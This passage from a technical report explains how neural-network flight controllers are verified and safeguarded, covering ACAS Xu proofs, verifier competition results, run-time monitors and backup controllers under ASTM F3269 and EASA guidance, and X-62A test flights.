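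Their verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts by letting neurons violate the ReLU rule and then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to fix all the others. The table shows seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, with the computing time for the queries that finished.

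| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
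| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The finished queries for all ten properties took about ten days of computing. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

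### What verifiers can handle now

The ten properties became a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools took part and three of them settled all the ACAS Xu queries. There are 186 queries because the organisers check four of the properties on all 45 networks. The three tools proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The limit was 116 seconds per query, and most took a few seconds. The three tools also settled the strong-turn property on which Reluplex had timed out.

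The ACAS Xu networks are tiny by current standards, with about 13,000 parameters each. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. On networks that read traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 queries, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The type of network and the size of the input region also matter.

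### The standards use tables

None of these proofs concerns equipment that a regulator has approved. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) prescribes an algorithm that uses lookup tables. The standards do not support the International Federation of Airworthiness's statement that "modern implementations" of ACAS X compress the table with deep neural networks. Manufacturers must follow DO-178C, and their equipment must reproduce the expected results on a suite of test encounters. A manufacturer needs its own safety case even for a few modifications that the standard anticipates, so replacing the tables with a network would presumably require at least that.

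The ACAS Xu standard rests on hazard analysis, stress testing, and validation of safety and operations, a process similar to the one for TCAS. During ACAS X's development, researchers also modelled the aircraft's motion and used theorem proving to assess the system's safety. That work covered the original system, not the neural network that compresses it.

ICAO, the UN aviation agency, added the airliner version, ACAS Xa, to its standards from November 2022 in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, based on the same safety simulation that had supported TCAS. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), describes ACAS Xa's "optimized resolution logic" and does not mention neural networks. The FAA classes missing or incorrect advice as hazardous and requires level B software. It accepts somewhat higher failure probabilities than usual at that level because pilots also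 look out for traffic and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa equipment took effect in February 2020, but by September 2023 nobody had applied for approval under it, and European rules still required TCAS. The compressed networks are still at the research stage.

### Whether the property is the right one

The developers decided that the behaviour in the 35 counterexamples in the second row of the table was acceptable and that the property had been too strict. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. A gap in the properties is more dangerous than an overly strict property because it produces no warning. A network can satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

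Few learned controllers have a specification as complete as that of ACAS Xu, whose original table gives an answer for every state. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid of network and table. Before flight, engineers identify the zones where the network departs from the table and might be unsafe, and they keep the table's entries for those zones. In flight, a check selects the network or the stored entries. Werner and colleagues say this "Safety Net" design saves memory while keeping the data correct.

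### Whether the flight computer matches the proof

Many verifiers treat the controller's arithmetic as exact, but a flight computer rounds its results, so two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Julian and colleagues found that the best and second-best advice often have similar scores, so a small error can change which one ranks first.

Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must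 meet the limits exactly, and a fixed software setup recalculates the output. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline verdicts still depend on numerical details.

Some tools address parts of this problem. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can analyse a network whose weights vary slightly, as they do when engineers store them with fewer digits. Engineers can also require a margin larger than the worst rounding error. Learning assurance still requires someone to check the converted model on the aircraft's computer.

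Verifiers also have bugs. On the ACAS Xu networks, three of the 13 tools returned wrong verdicts or invalid counterexamples. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, far more than the winner did. ACT may be better at these queries, but the benchmark is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers removed most queries with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

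### Whether the whole flight is safe

The Reluplex properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move. A series of turns that each look reasonable might still bring the aircraft together.

Closed-loop reachability deals with this directly. The verifier starts with a set of possible aircraft states and calculates every command the network could give. It then applies the equations of motion to get the set of states a moment later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a collision, the system is safe for that period. The sets are usually slightly too large, as in the interval example, and the excess can build up until the verifier can no longer rule out a collision that would never happen. NNV and CORA, another competition entrant, can both do this analysis.

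Other researchers look for a property of a single step that guarantees safety indefinitely. They may define a set of safe states and prove that the controller always keeps the vehicle within it. Or they may find a quantity that behaves like energy and prove that it always falls, so that the vehicle settles down. In the 2026 competition, two tools resolved all 80 energy-type queries for a simulated quadrotor, proving 68 and refuting 12.

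These proofs apply to a model of the vehicle, so they account for gusts, worn actuators and slow pilots only if the model includes them. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small neural network approximates the equations of motion, and the proof does not cover any error in that approximation. The control tasks in the competition's safe-set benchmark have two to six state variables.

### Whether anyone can specify an image

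The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "intruder ahead and close" with a few inequalities. Nobody knows how to describe every image of a runway half a mile away like this, so most proofs about image networks start from one image and show that small changes to its pixels do not change the result. Such a proof does not cover a different runway or unusual tyre marks.

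Some benchmarks use more realistic changes, but these are often tiny. One covers the effect of moving an indoor robot's camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 queries.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. One controller in the competition steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its designers joined it to a network that generates images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so an engineer can state a region in physical terms. The 60 queries concerned whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula, which makes the closed-loop analysis easier. The leading verifiers settled all of them, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

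The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce images of standing water on the taxiway, the proof does not apply in those conditions. To rely on the proof, an applicant would have to show that the generator represents the real world well enough, which is much the same problem as showing that training data are representative.

### What credit a proof earns

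DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets a proof replace some tests of conventional software. It assumes detailed written requirements, which a trained network lacks.

Current guidance allows proofs about learned components but does not establish how much they count as evidence. Werner and colleagues note that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, in April 2023. Collins has also given VNN-COMP three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part, and seven tools settled all 62 queries about them.

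In the United States, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, includes formal methods among the relevant evidence. It does not cover how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality. A proof could bound one property on the FAA's list, the output's sensitivity to small input changes. For now, an applicant would have to negotiate with the regulator on each project to replace testing with such a proof.

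## Run-time monitors and backup controllers

Run-time assurance guards against a learned controller misbehaving in flight despite the tests and proofs done beforehand. The learned controller steers, while conventional software monitors the vehicle and overrides the controller before it can do harm. Most of the verification then concerns the conventional software, which engineers already know how to verify under DO-178C.

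The basic form of run-time assurance is the simplex architecture. Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and in 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha presented the idea as using simplicity to control complexity, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recount in *ASTM F3269*. Sha's design protects a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. It has four parts:

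- The untrusted controller steers most of the time. It may be a neural network.
- The recovery controller is simple enough to verify and does something limited, such as braking or levelling the wings.
- The monitor repeatedly compares the vehicle's position and motion with limits that engineers set in advance.
- The switch passes on the commands of one controller at a time, as the monitor directs.

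Most of the difficulty is in the switching rule. The monitor has to switch to the recovery controller while recovery is still possible, and it may be too late once the vehicle has broken a limit. Engineers must therefore work out beforehand what the recovery controller can achieve from every state the vehicle might be in.

### How early the monitor must act

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states that satisfy the safety limits now from the smaller set of states in which the vehicle can go on satisfying them. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour is in the first set but not the second, because it has not hit the wall yet but is going to.

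The recoverable set is the set of states from which a particular recovery controller can still keep the vehicle safe. Let *x* be the vehicle's present state, such as its position and speed, and let *φ*(*x*) be a quantity that must not fall below zero, such as the distance to an obstacle. If *x*(*t*) is the state *t* seconds after the monitor orders a recovery, the recoverable set is:

*R* = {*x* : *φ*(*x*(*t*)) ≥ 0 for every *t* ≥ 0}

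The set of recoverable states depends on the recovery controller as well as on the vehicle. A controller that can steer around an obstacle can recover from more states than one that can only brake, but it is harder to verify.

Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at *v* = 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The recovery controller brakes at *b* = 5 m/s², and there is a delay of *τ* = 0.2 seconds between the measurement and the start of braking. The car needs this much room:

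*d* = *vτ* + *v*² ÷ 2*b* = 4 + 40 = 44 metres

The monitor must act by the time the car is 44 metres from the obstacle, because braking any later cannot prevent a collision. Until then, the learned controller can operate without restriction.

If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too high, the obstacle is only 39 metres away when the sensor shows 44, and the car hits it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). To allow for this error, engineers have to move the trigger to 49 metres. But with that trigger, if the sensor instead reads 5 metres too low, the monitor acts at a true distance of 54 metres and stops the car 10 metres short of the obstacle, perhaps when the learned controller was about to brake safely by itself.

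A wrong assumption about the brakes can be more dangerous than the sensor error. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², a recovery that begins at 44 metres ends in a collision at nearly 13 m/s. The calculation also assumes that the car holds a steady speed during the 0.2-second delay, when the untrusted controller is still in charge. If the controller accelerates the car at 3 m/s² during that time, the car needs 46.5 metres to stop. Without evidence about the controller, engineers have to assume that it will give the worst command available to it.

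A formula describes the whole recoverable set for one car and one obstacle, but an aircraft among mountains has far too many possible states. Its monitor can instead predict, many times a second, where the recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft from its present state, and start the manoeuvre when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that on-board computers have only recently become fast enough to do this for non-trivial systems.

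### Correcting the command

A simplex switch gives the learned controller full authority up to a boundary and none beyond it. Other designs use a filter, which changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires. The filter relies on a barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the learned controller asks for the command *w*, the filter chooses the command *u* that solves this problem:

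minimise (*u* − *w*)², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The condition lets *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so the vehicle never crosses the edge. The constant *α* sets how close the vehicle can get to the edge before the filter acts strongly.

In the braking example, with the delay left out, *h* is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*² ÷ 2*b*. The command *u* is the car's acceleration. Since *d* shrinks at the rate *v* and *v* changes at the rate *u*, the condition works out as:

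*u* ≤ *b*(*αh* ÷ *v* − 1)

The table gives the limit for a car at 20 m/s when *α* is 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Room left after an emergency stop (*h*) | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learned controller asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 60 metres, the filter reduces it to zero. If the controller is already braking at 3 m/s² at 50 metres, the filter changes nothing. Passengers would feel the car slow down gradually instead of making an emergency stop, but the filter intervenes well before a switch would. Engineers can delay the intervention by raising *α*, which makes the braking more abrupt.

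The guarantee again holds only if the car behaves as modelled, and a wet road invalidates it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend modelling a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction. The safe set then shrinks, because the vehicle must be able to recover even in the worst case within that range.

### Auto GCAS protects a human pilot

Some evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered American F-16s in autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

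In this case the student was the untrusted controller and the pull-up was the recovery. Auto GCAS is already in service, and it shows that an automatic monitor can take control from a pilot at the right moment. It is weaker evidence about learned controllers, because monitoring them is a different job.

An F-16 has a trained pilot who seldom needs rescuing. If Auto GCAS misses a dive, the aircraft crashes as it would have without the system. An unassured neural network may be allowed to fly only because a monitor checks it, so a miss by the monitor causes an accident that would not have happened if the network had not been allowed to fly. The Air Force could also use decades of accident records to learn how often pilots fly into the ground, whereas a new network has no such record and each retrained version may behave differently.

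Military research has since moved toward learned controllers. This research includes a study of filtering under military airworthiness criteria and flights by the experimental X-62A. Civil work has mainly gone into developing a standard.

### NASA's monitors and the ASTM standard

A learned controller usually needs more than one monitor. A drone might need one for the ground, another for other aircraft and a third for the edge of its permitted area. Their commands can conflict, as when the ground monitor commands a climb while the traffic monitor commands a descent. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center worked on this problem in a project called Traveler, which produced the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture. In 2020 Skoog, Hook and Ryan proposed an initial scheme that settles such conflicts according to risk. The project also raised the question of how much recertification a change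 to the untrusted controller should require.

This was research, but according to Nagarajan and colleagues some of the ideas shaped the second edition of F3269, a standard from the American standards body ASTM. The first edition appeared in 2017 and the second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, in November 2021. The standard uses "complex function" for any component that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance. This includes learned controllers and ordinary commercial products whose makers will not release the source code.

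F3269 keeps Sha's four parts and adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor uses them. It can check independent measurements against known physics, for example whether a change in altitude fits the measured rate of climb. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch, recovery controller and input manager must all meet the assurance level that the complex function's job requires. If a neural network does a level A job, those components must all reach level A, so the most demanding assurance work is still needed, but on simpler components.

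The applicant must also show that, for every condition in which the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery controller can deal with it. Where either is missing, the applicant must develop one or rule out operation in that condition. For example, if a drone's network can fly it at 30 m/s but its recovery controller works only up to 20 m/s, the drone may fly no faster than 20 m/s.

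The 2017 edition focused on drones, but regulators could apply it to other aviation operations. ASTM also wrote the 2021 edition with drones in mind, but says it may suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems too. Its catalogue title, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, no longer mentions unmanned aircraft. The new edition allows a human to act as the complex function or the recovery controller. Its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot, a neural network that adapts a drone's flight controls, and Auto GCAS.

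ASTM also expects the approach to make the complex function cheaper and faster to change. If the safety argument depends on the monitor, a company can improve its network after certification with few changes to the approval. Otherwise, regulators expect a new round of assurance for every retrained model.

### The Collins taxiing demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) describes an architecture that Collins Aerospace built around a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi. The company based the architecture on the 2017 edition of F3269 and used several kinds of monitor. The team generated the critical parts from formal specifications so that the code would match them. The demonstration showed that the architecture could keep the aircraft safe even though the network had defects.

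This result is useful because the monitors had real faults to contain. It does not establish how often the architecture would fail, which would require many more runs or an argument about the independence of its parts. Taxiing is also unusually easy to protect, since an aircraft on the ground can usually brake to a stop. The work was research and did not lead to an approved product. EASA has since studied a taxiing system with Boeing as an example application in its Concept Paper.

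### Whether the FAA has accepted F3269

ASTM wrote in the 2017 edition that it expected the practice to become an acceptable means of compliance. An FAA software specialist co-wrote the explanation of the revision with Nagarajan, so the agency knows the standard well. But according to the 2021 edition, there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

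The FAA publishes a list of the ASTM standards it accepts for small aeroplanes. The main table in its *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which took effect on 18 November, lists F3254 and then F3309. It omits F3269, so that standard is not one that any applicant can simply adopt.

F3269's absence from the table does not show that the FAA has rejected it. The table is for traditional small aeroplanes, and the FAA says that novel designs need a separate evaluation. An applicant can also propose a method for a single project. The FAA allows this for F3239, an electric propulsion standard that it "does not universally accept", and an applicant could presumably do the same with F3269.

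For drones, the FAA may instead write criteria for a single model. Wing Aviation applied for a type certificate for its Hummingbird drone in September 2018, and the criteria published by the FAA (2024) took effect more than five years later. The FAA could agree to the use of run-time assurance in a project like this without the agreement appearing in a general list. No public record shows that the FAA has accepted F3269, an industry standard, as a means of compliance for an approved product. For now, applicants may propose it, but the FAA does not have to accept it.

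Run-time monitors have a more modest use under European drone rules. In EASA's "specific" category, the requirements for a drone depend on the risk of the particular operation. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could reduce that risk by enforcing limits on altitude, speed or area. The monitor need not examine the network, because keeping the drone within an empty field, for example, already makes the network's mistakes less likely to hurt anyone.

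### What EASA lets a safety net replace

EASA covers monitors under safety risk mitigation in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper. It accepts that applicants may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk warrants another layer of protection. An extra layer is more likely to be needed if the function is more critical or the AI level is higher (the machine has more authority relative to the human). The applicant also considers relevant in-service experience.

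Objective SRM-02 requires the applicant to provide that protection. EASA suggests monitoring the learned component's output and, if necessary, disabling the component and handing over to a traditional backup, an arrangement it calls a safety net. It also suggests giving users a way to switch off an AI function whose errors distract them. EASA covers monitoring a network's inputs and confidence separately, under explainability.

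A safety net can make up for partial coverage of learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics. The safety assessment has to come first because nobody will build a monitor for a hazard it missed. In the braking example, engineers can design a monitor for collisions because somebody has already identified collision as a hazard and worked out when it becomes unavoidable.

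The safety assessment also covers the monitor, since a false alarm can be dangerous. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may crash into it. EASA may require the monitor to be independent of the learned component.

Issue 2 is only guidance, and the concession is also limited because EASA refers to *partial* coverage. An applicant could use a safety net to compensate for, say, missing training images of desert runways, but would still have to plan the training, manage the data and test the model.

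It is less clear what Proposed Issue 3 will change. EASA's announcement says that it adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, but mentions no change to the rule on safety nets. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that applicants must always carry out all of the first block of work, which includes the safety assessment. If so, the main limit still applies. Neither source shows whether EASA has reworded SRM-01 and SRM-02.

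The same post describes a new kind of monitor for systems that operate without a person. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system would do the monitoring that a human does at lower levels of automation. The post also describes risk mitigation as a way to manage advanced automation, whereas Issue 2 presents it mainly as a way to cover gaps in other evidence. The monitor would then be a normal part of any highly automated system, even one with complete learning assurance.

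### How often the learned controller needs rescuing

A verified monitor guarantees safety whatever the untrusted controller does, at least in the mathematical model, and the proof gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex. The learned part still needs some assurance, however. The 2017 edition of F3269 assumed that nobody would certify the complex function, but it still told manufacturers to design and test it to work as intended. Hobbs and colleagues also write that run-time assurance does not replace "some level of confidence" in the primary controller.

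Arithmetic supports them. Suppose that one rescue in 10,000 fails, because of an unusual gust or a worn actuator, and that the learned controller needs rescuing once every ten hours. That gives an accident every 100,000 hours, a rate 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. To meet the limit with the same monitor, someone would have to show that the controller needs rescuing no more than once every 100,000 hours.

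The vehicle can also switch back and forth between the two controllers at the boundary of the safe region, which engineers call chattering. They can reduce it by requiring the vehicle to move well inside that region before the learned controller takes over again. Even then, the learned controller may resume in a situation its training did not include. The 2017 edition of F3269 treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was malfunctioning, and warned that unnecessary recoveries undermine users' confidence.

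A monitor makes the evidence much easier to collect. Testing a controller directly against the catastrophic limit takes three billion hours, whereas showing that it needs rescuing less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a rescue. If only one rescue in a million fails, about 3,000 hours are enough. A company can run tests for that long, and if the monitor works, most of the controller's mistakes during them will do no harm.

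A company that retrains its network need not verify the monitor again, but it must measure again how often the monitor intervenes, because the new version may need it more often than the old one. This limits how quickly the company can update the network. Nagarajan and colleagues report that a 2016 study of autopilots by Hook and colleagues found that the complex function need not be a complete black box. An applicant can claim partial credit for whatever assurance work it has done on that function.

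### What the monitor cannot see

All these figures assume that the monitor does not fail for the same reason as the controller, but a shared sensor breaks that assumption. Suppose that a network gives dangerous guidance once in 1,000 hours, and that 1 per cent of those cases are caused by a faulty position signal that also misleads the monitor. Dangerous guidance then gets through once in 100,000 hours, even if the monitor catches every other case. More rigorous work on the monitor's software would not reduce that rate, because the software would be responding correctly to false data.

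Engineers can give the monitor other sensors, and the input manager in F3269 is meant to reject inconsistent data. Monitoring is harder when the learned component does the perception. To check a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images, a monitor needs another way to detect obstacles, and an equally good one would make the network largely unnecessary.

A monitor can often work with much less information than the controller needs. A network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centreline has to estimate its distance from the line to within a metre or so. A monitor that prevents excursions only has to detect when the aircraft is getting close to the taxiway edge, and a satellite position may be good enough for that. Such a monitor does not help with a small object on the taxiway that only the camera can detect, so the evidence for that hazard has to come from the network itself.

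A monitor misses hazards that its limits do not cover. An aircraft can stay on the centreline while it taxis onto a runway where another aircraft is landing. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, not with other aircraft. The coverage analysis in F3269 should reveal a missing monitor for a known hazard, but it starts from a list of dimensions that the designer chooses, such as speed or sensor range. As with the ten properties for the collision-avoidance networks, there is no warning when the list is incomplete.

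### When there is nowhere safe to go

The braking example is easy partly because a stationary car is usually safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. For a drone, the 2017 edition of F3269 suggests recoveries such as returning to level flight, landing automatically or using a recovery system such as a parachute. These work over open country, but a drone parachuting onto a crowded street endangers the people below. Hobbs and colleagues accept that run-time assurance is not appropriate in every case.

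Handing control to a person does not necessarily solve this. In the braking example, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need 70 metres to stop, compared with 44 for the automatic system, and a driver who had stopped paying attention would need even more. The monitor would have to warn the driver much earlier, when there is less evidence that anything is wrong, so it would give more false alarms.

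Defenders of run-time assurance can answer that operators should choose conditions in which a fallback exists. An aircraft can taxi slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, and a drone can follow a route that always keeps a landing site within reach. Designers can also provide several recovery controllers, so that the vehicle can lose some abilities without abandoning the whole task. F3269 allows this, although each recovery controller is another component to verify.

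For some tasks, the recovery controller has to do the whole job, only less well. The hybrid collision-avoidance design, for example, falls back on the original table's advice wherever the network might be unsafe. The network offers better performance or a smaller memory, and a conventional method can take over at any moment. By contrast, an aircraft that relies entirely on a network's view of the runway to land can climb away and try again while it has enough height and fuel, but in the last seconds before touchdown it has no better source of guidance than the network being monitored.

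## Military flight trials and weapons reviews

Armed forces can let an untrusted controller fly before the problems described so far are solved. The same service often buys, flies and certifies an aircraft, so it bears the consequences of delays as well as accidents.

In the US military, engineers select the criteria that apply to an aircraft and its mission from MIL-HDBK-516C, a Defense Department handbook of airworthiness criteria. If the aircraft fails a criterion, they describe the hazard, estimate its likelihood and severity, and ask a designated official to accept the risk in writing. The official might let a prototype fly over an empty desert range in daylight but not over a town.

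Autonomous weapons need a review of whether they may use force, separate from any airworthiness assessment, because an aircraft can fly perfectly and still attack the wrong target.

### A neural controller under the airworthiness handbook

The handbook assumes that engineers can check a control function directly against the aircraft, as they can when it consists of simple linear formulas. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked how a neural network could meet the criteria if a safety filter of the kind described in section 4 corrected its commands. The team came from two engineering firms and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). They wrote the handbook's unstated reasoning as:

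*C* ∧ *V* ∴ *P*

If engineers have verified the controller (*C*) and the vehicle (*V*), they may conclude that the aircraft has the safety property *P*, such as staying clear of other aircraft. For a complex neural network, nobody can verify *C*. Adding a filter, *R*, changes the reasoning to:

*C*′ ∧ *R* ∧ *V*′ ∴ *P*

Here *C*′ and *V*′ are shorter lists of properties that are easier to verify. The "therefore" stands for a judgement based on evidence, not a mathematical proof, so a reviewer has to see the whole argument before accepting it. The team examined the criteria relevant to autonomous control in the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems.

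| Part of the handbook | Result for the filtered network |
|---|---|
| Most of the relevant criteria in sections 14 and 15 | The handbook's own methods would do |
| 15.2.3, which calls for a plan to verify every function of the system | Needs a new argument based on the filter, with no stated limitation |
| 14.3.3, which calls for an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events | Needs the same argument, which satisfies it only in part |
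| Other sections, including 4 and 6 on systems and control behaviour | Not analysed |

The argument only partly satisfies 14.3.3 because the filter, like any monitor, prevents only the hazards its constraints cover. Those constraints may not cover running out of fuel, for example.

The new arguments require 51 pieces of evidence. To show that the filter's equations are right, for example, an applicant would need an authority-approved specification of each safety constraint, reviewed models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as gusts, simulations, and checks that the simulations are valid. Mathematical analysis is the largest category of evidence.

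The study analyses an abstract design. Nobody submitted an aircraft, and the paper states that its views are not the official position of the Air Force. Only two criteria in two sections needed a new kind of argument, which is encouraging. But the team ran out of time for sections 4 and 6, where a reviewer would probably ask the harder questions about how the aircraft handles.

### How the X-62A let unproven agents fly

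The Air Force put learned agents in a fighter without waiting for such an argument. The fighter was the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to imitate other aircraft. A 2022 upgrade let it carry autonomy software from different developers.

Two programmes flew learned agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, trained agents to dogfight. A programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) worked on navigation and on fights beyond visual range. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four developers whose agents flew for ACE, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. AFRL counted 12 flights for the two programmes between 1 and 16 December. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16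 the Air Force is using* (2023) instead reports about eight flights for ACE and about six for AFRL, and dates the first flight to 9 December.

In September 2023 the ACE agents flew against a human pilot in a real F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the official account, reports that the ACE team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Those 21 flights cover ACE alone and began in December 2022, so they overlap with AFRL's 12 flights.

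Civil practice would require new tests and new trace records for changes on that scale. The X-62A team could move faster because its safety argument relied on safeguards outside the agents. The Air Current describes "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the software at any time.

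This is the simplex architecture with a person as the last recovery controller. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. The experimental computers are separate from the F-16's own flight controls, and the school used its first flights after the upgrade to check that the computers had not disturbed those controls.

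An official on AFRL's programme said that the safety trips let the team change an agent and fly it again within hours without running into airworthiness problems. Aerospace America reported that engineers often made changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory coordinated the changes for each ACE test, including new agents, test points and control laws.

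The agents still had to pass some tests before they flew. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Defense Department update saying that the team trained and tested them for compliance with safety rules "in advance of formal verification methods". The rules covered the aircraft's limits, collisions with the ground or other aircraft, combat training rules, and the zones in which an agent could use its simulated weapons.

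*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) studies an imaginary test, Have Leash, which shows how narrow the conditions for such flights can be. A neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A filter would correct the network's commands, safety trips would disconnect both the network and the filter if necessary, and a safety pilot would monitor all three. The flights would take place by day, in clear weather and between fixed altitudes, with no other traffic nearby except a photographer's aircraft. At first, the lead aircraft could be a computer simulation, so that a mistake by the wingman could not cause a collision.

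### From simulated opponents to real sensors

The early X-62A VISTA flights left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, notes that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries.

The Air Force filled one of these gaps in April 2026, when agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept a real aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel set of flights that tested an outside developer's agent and new rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users.

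Researchers have also flown a safety filter on the X-62A, which was one of the aims of Have Leash. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter completed all 14 test points in a week of flying, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A determined pilot is a fair test of the filter, but because a human supplied the commands throughout, the flights provide no evidence about how often a learned agent would need correcting.

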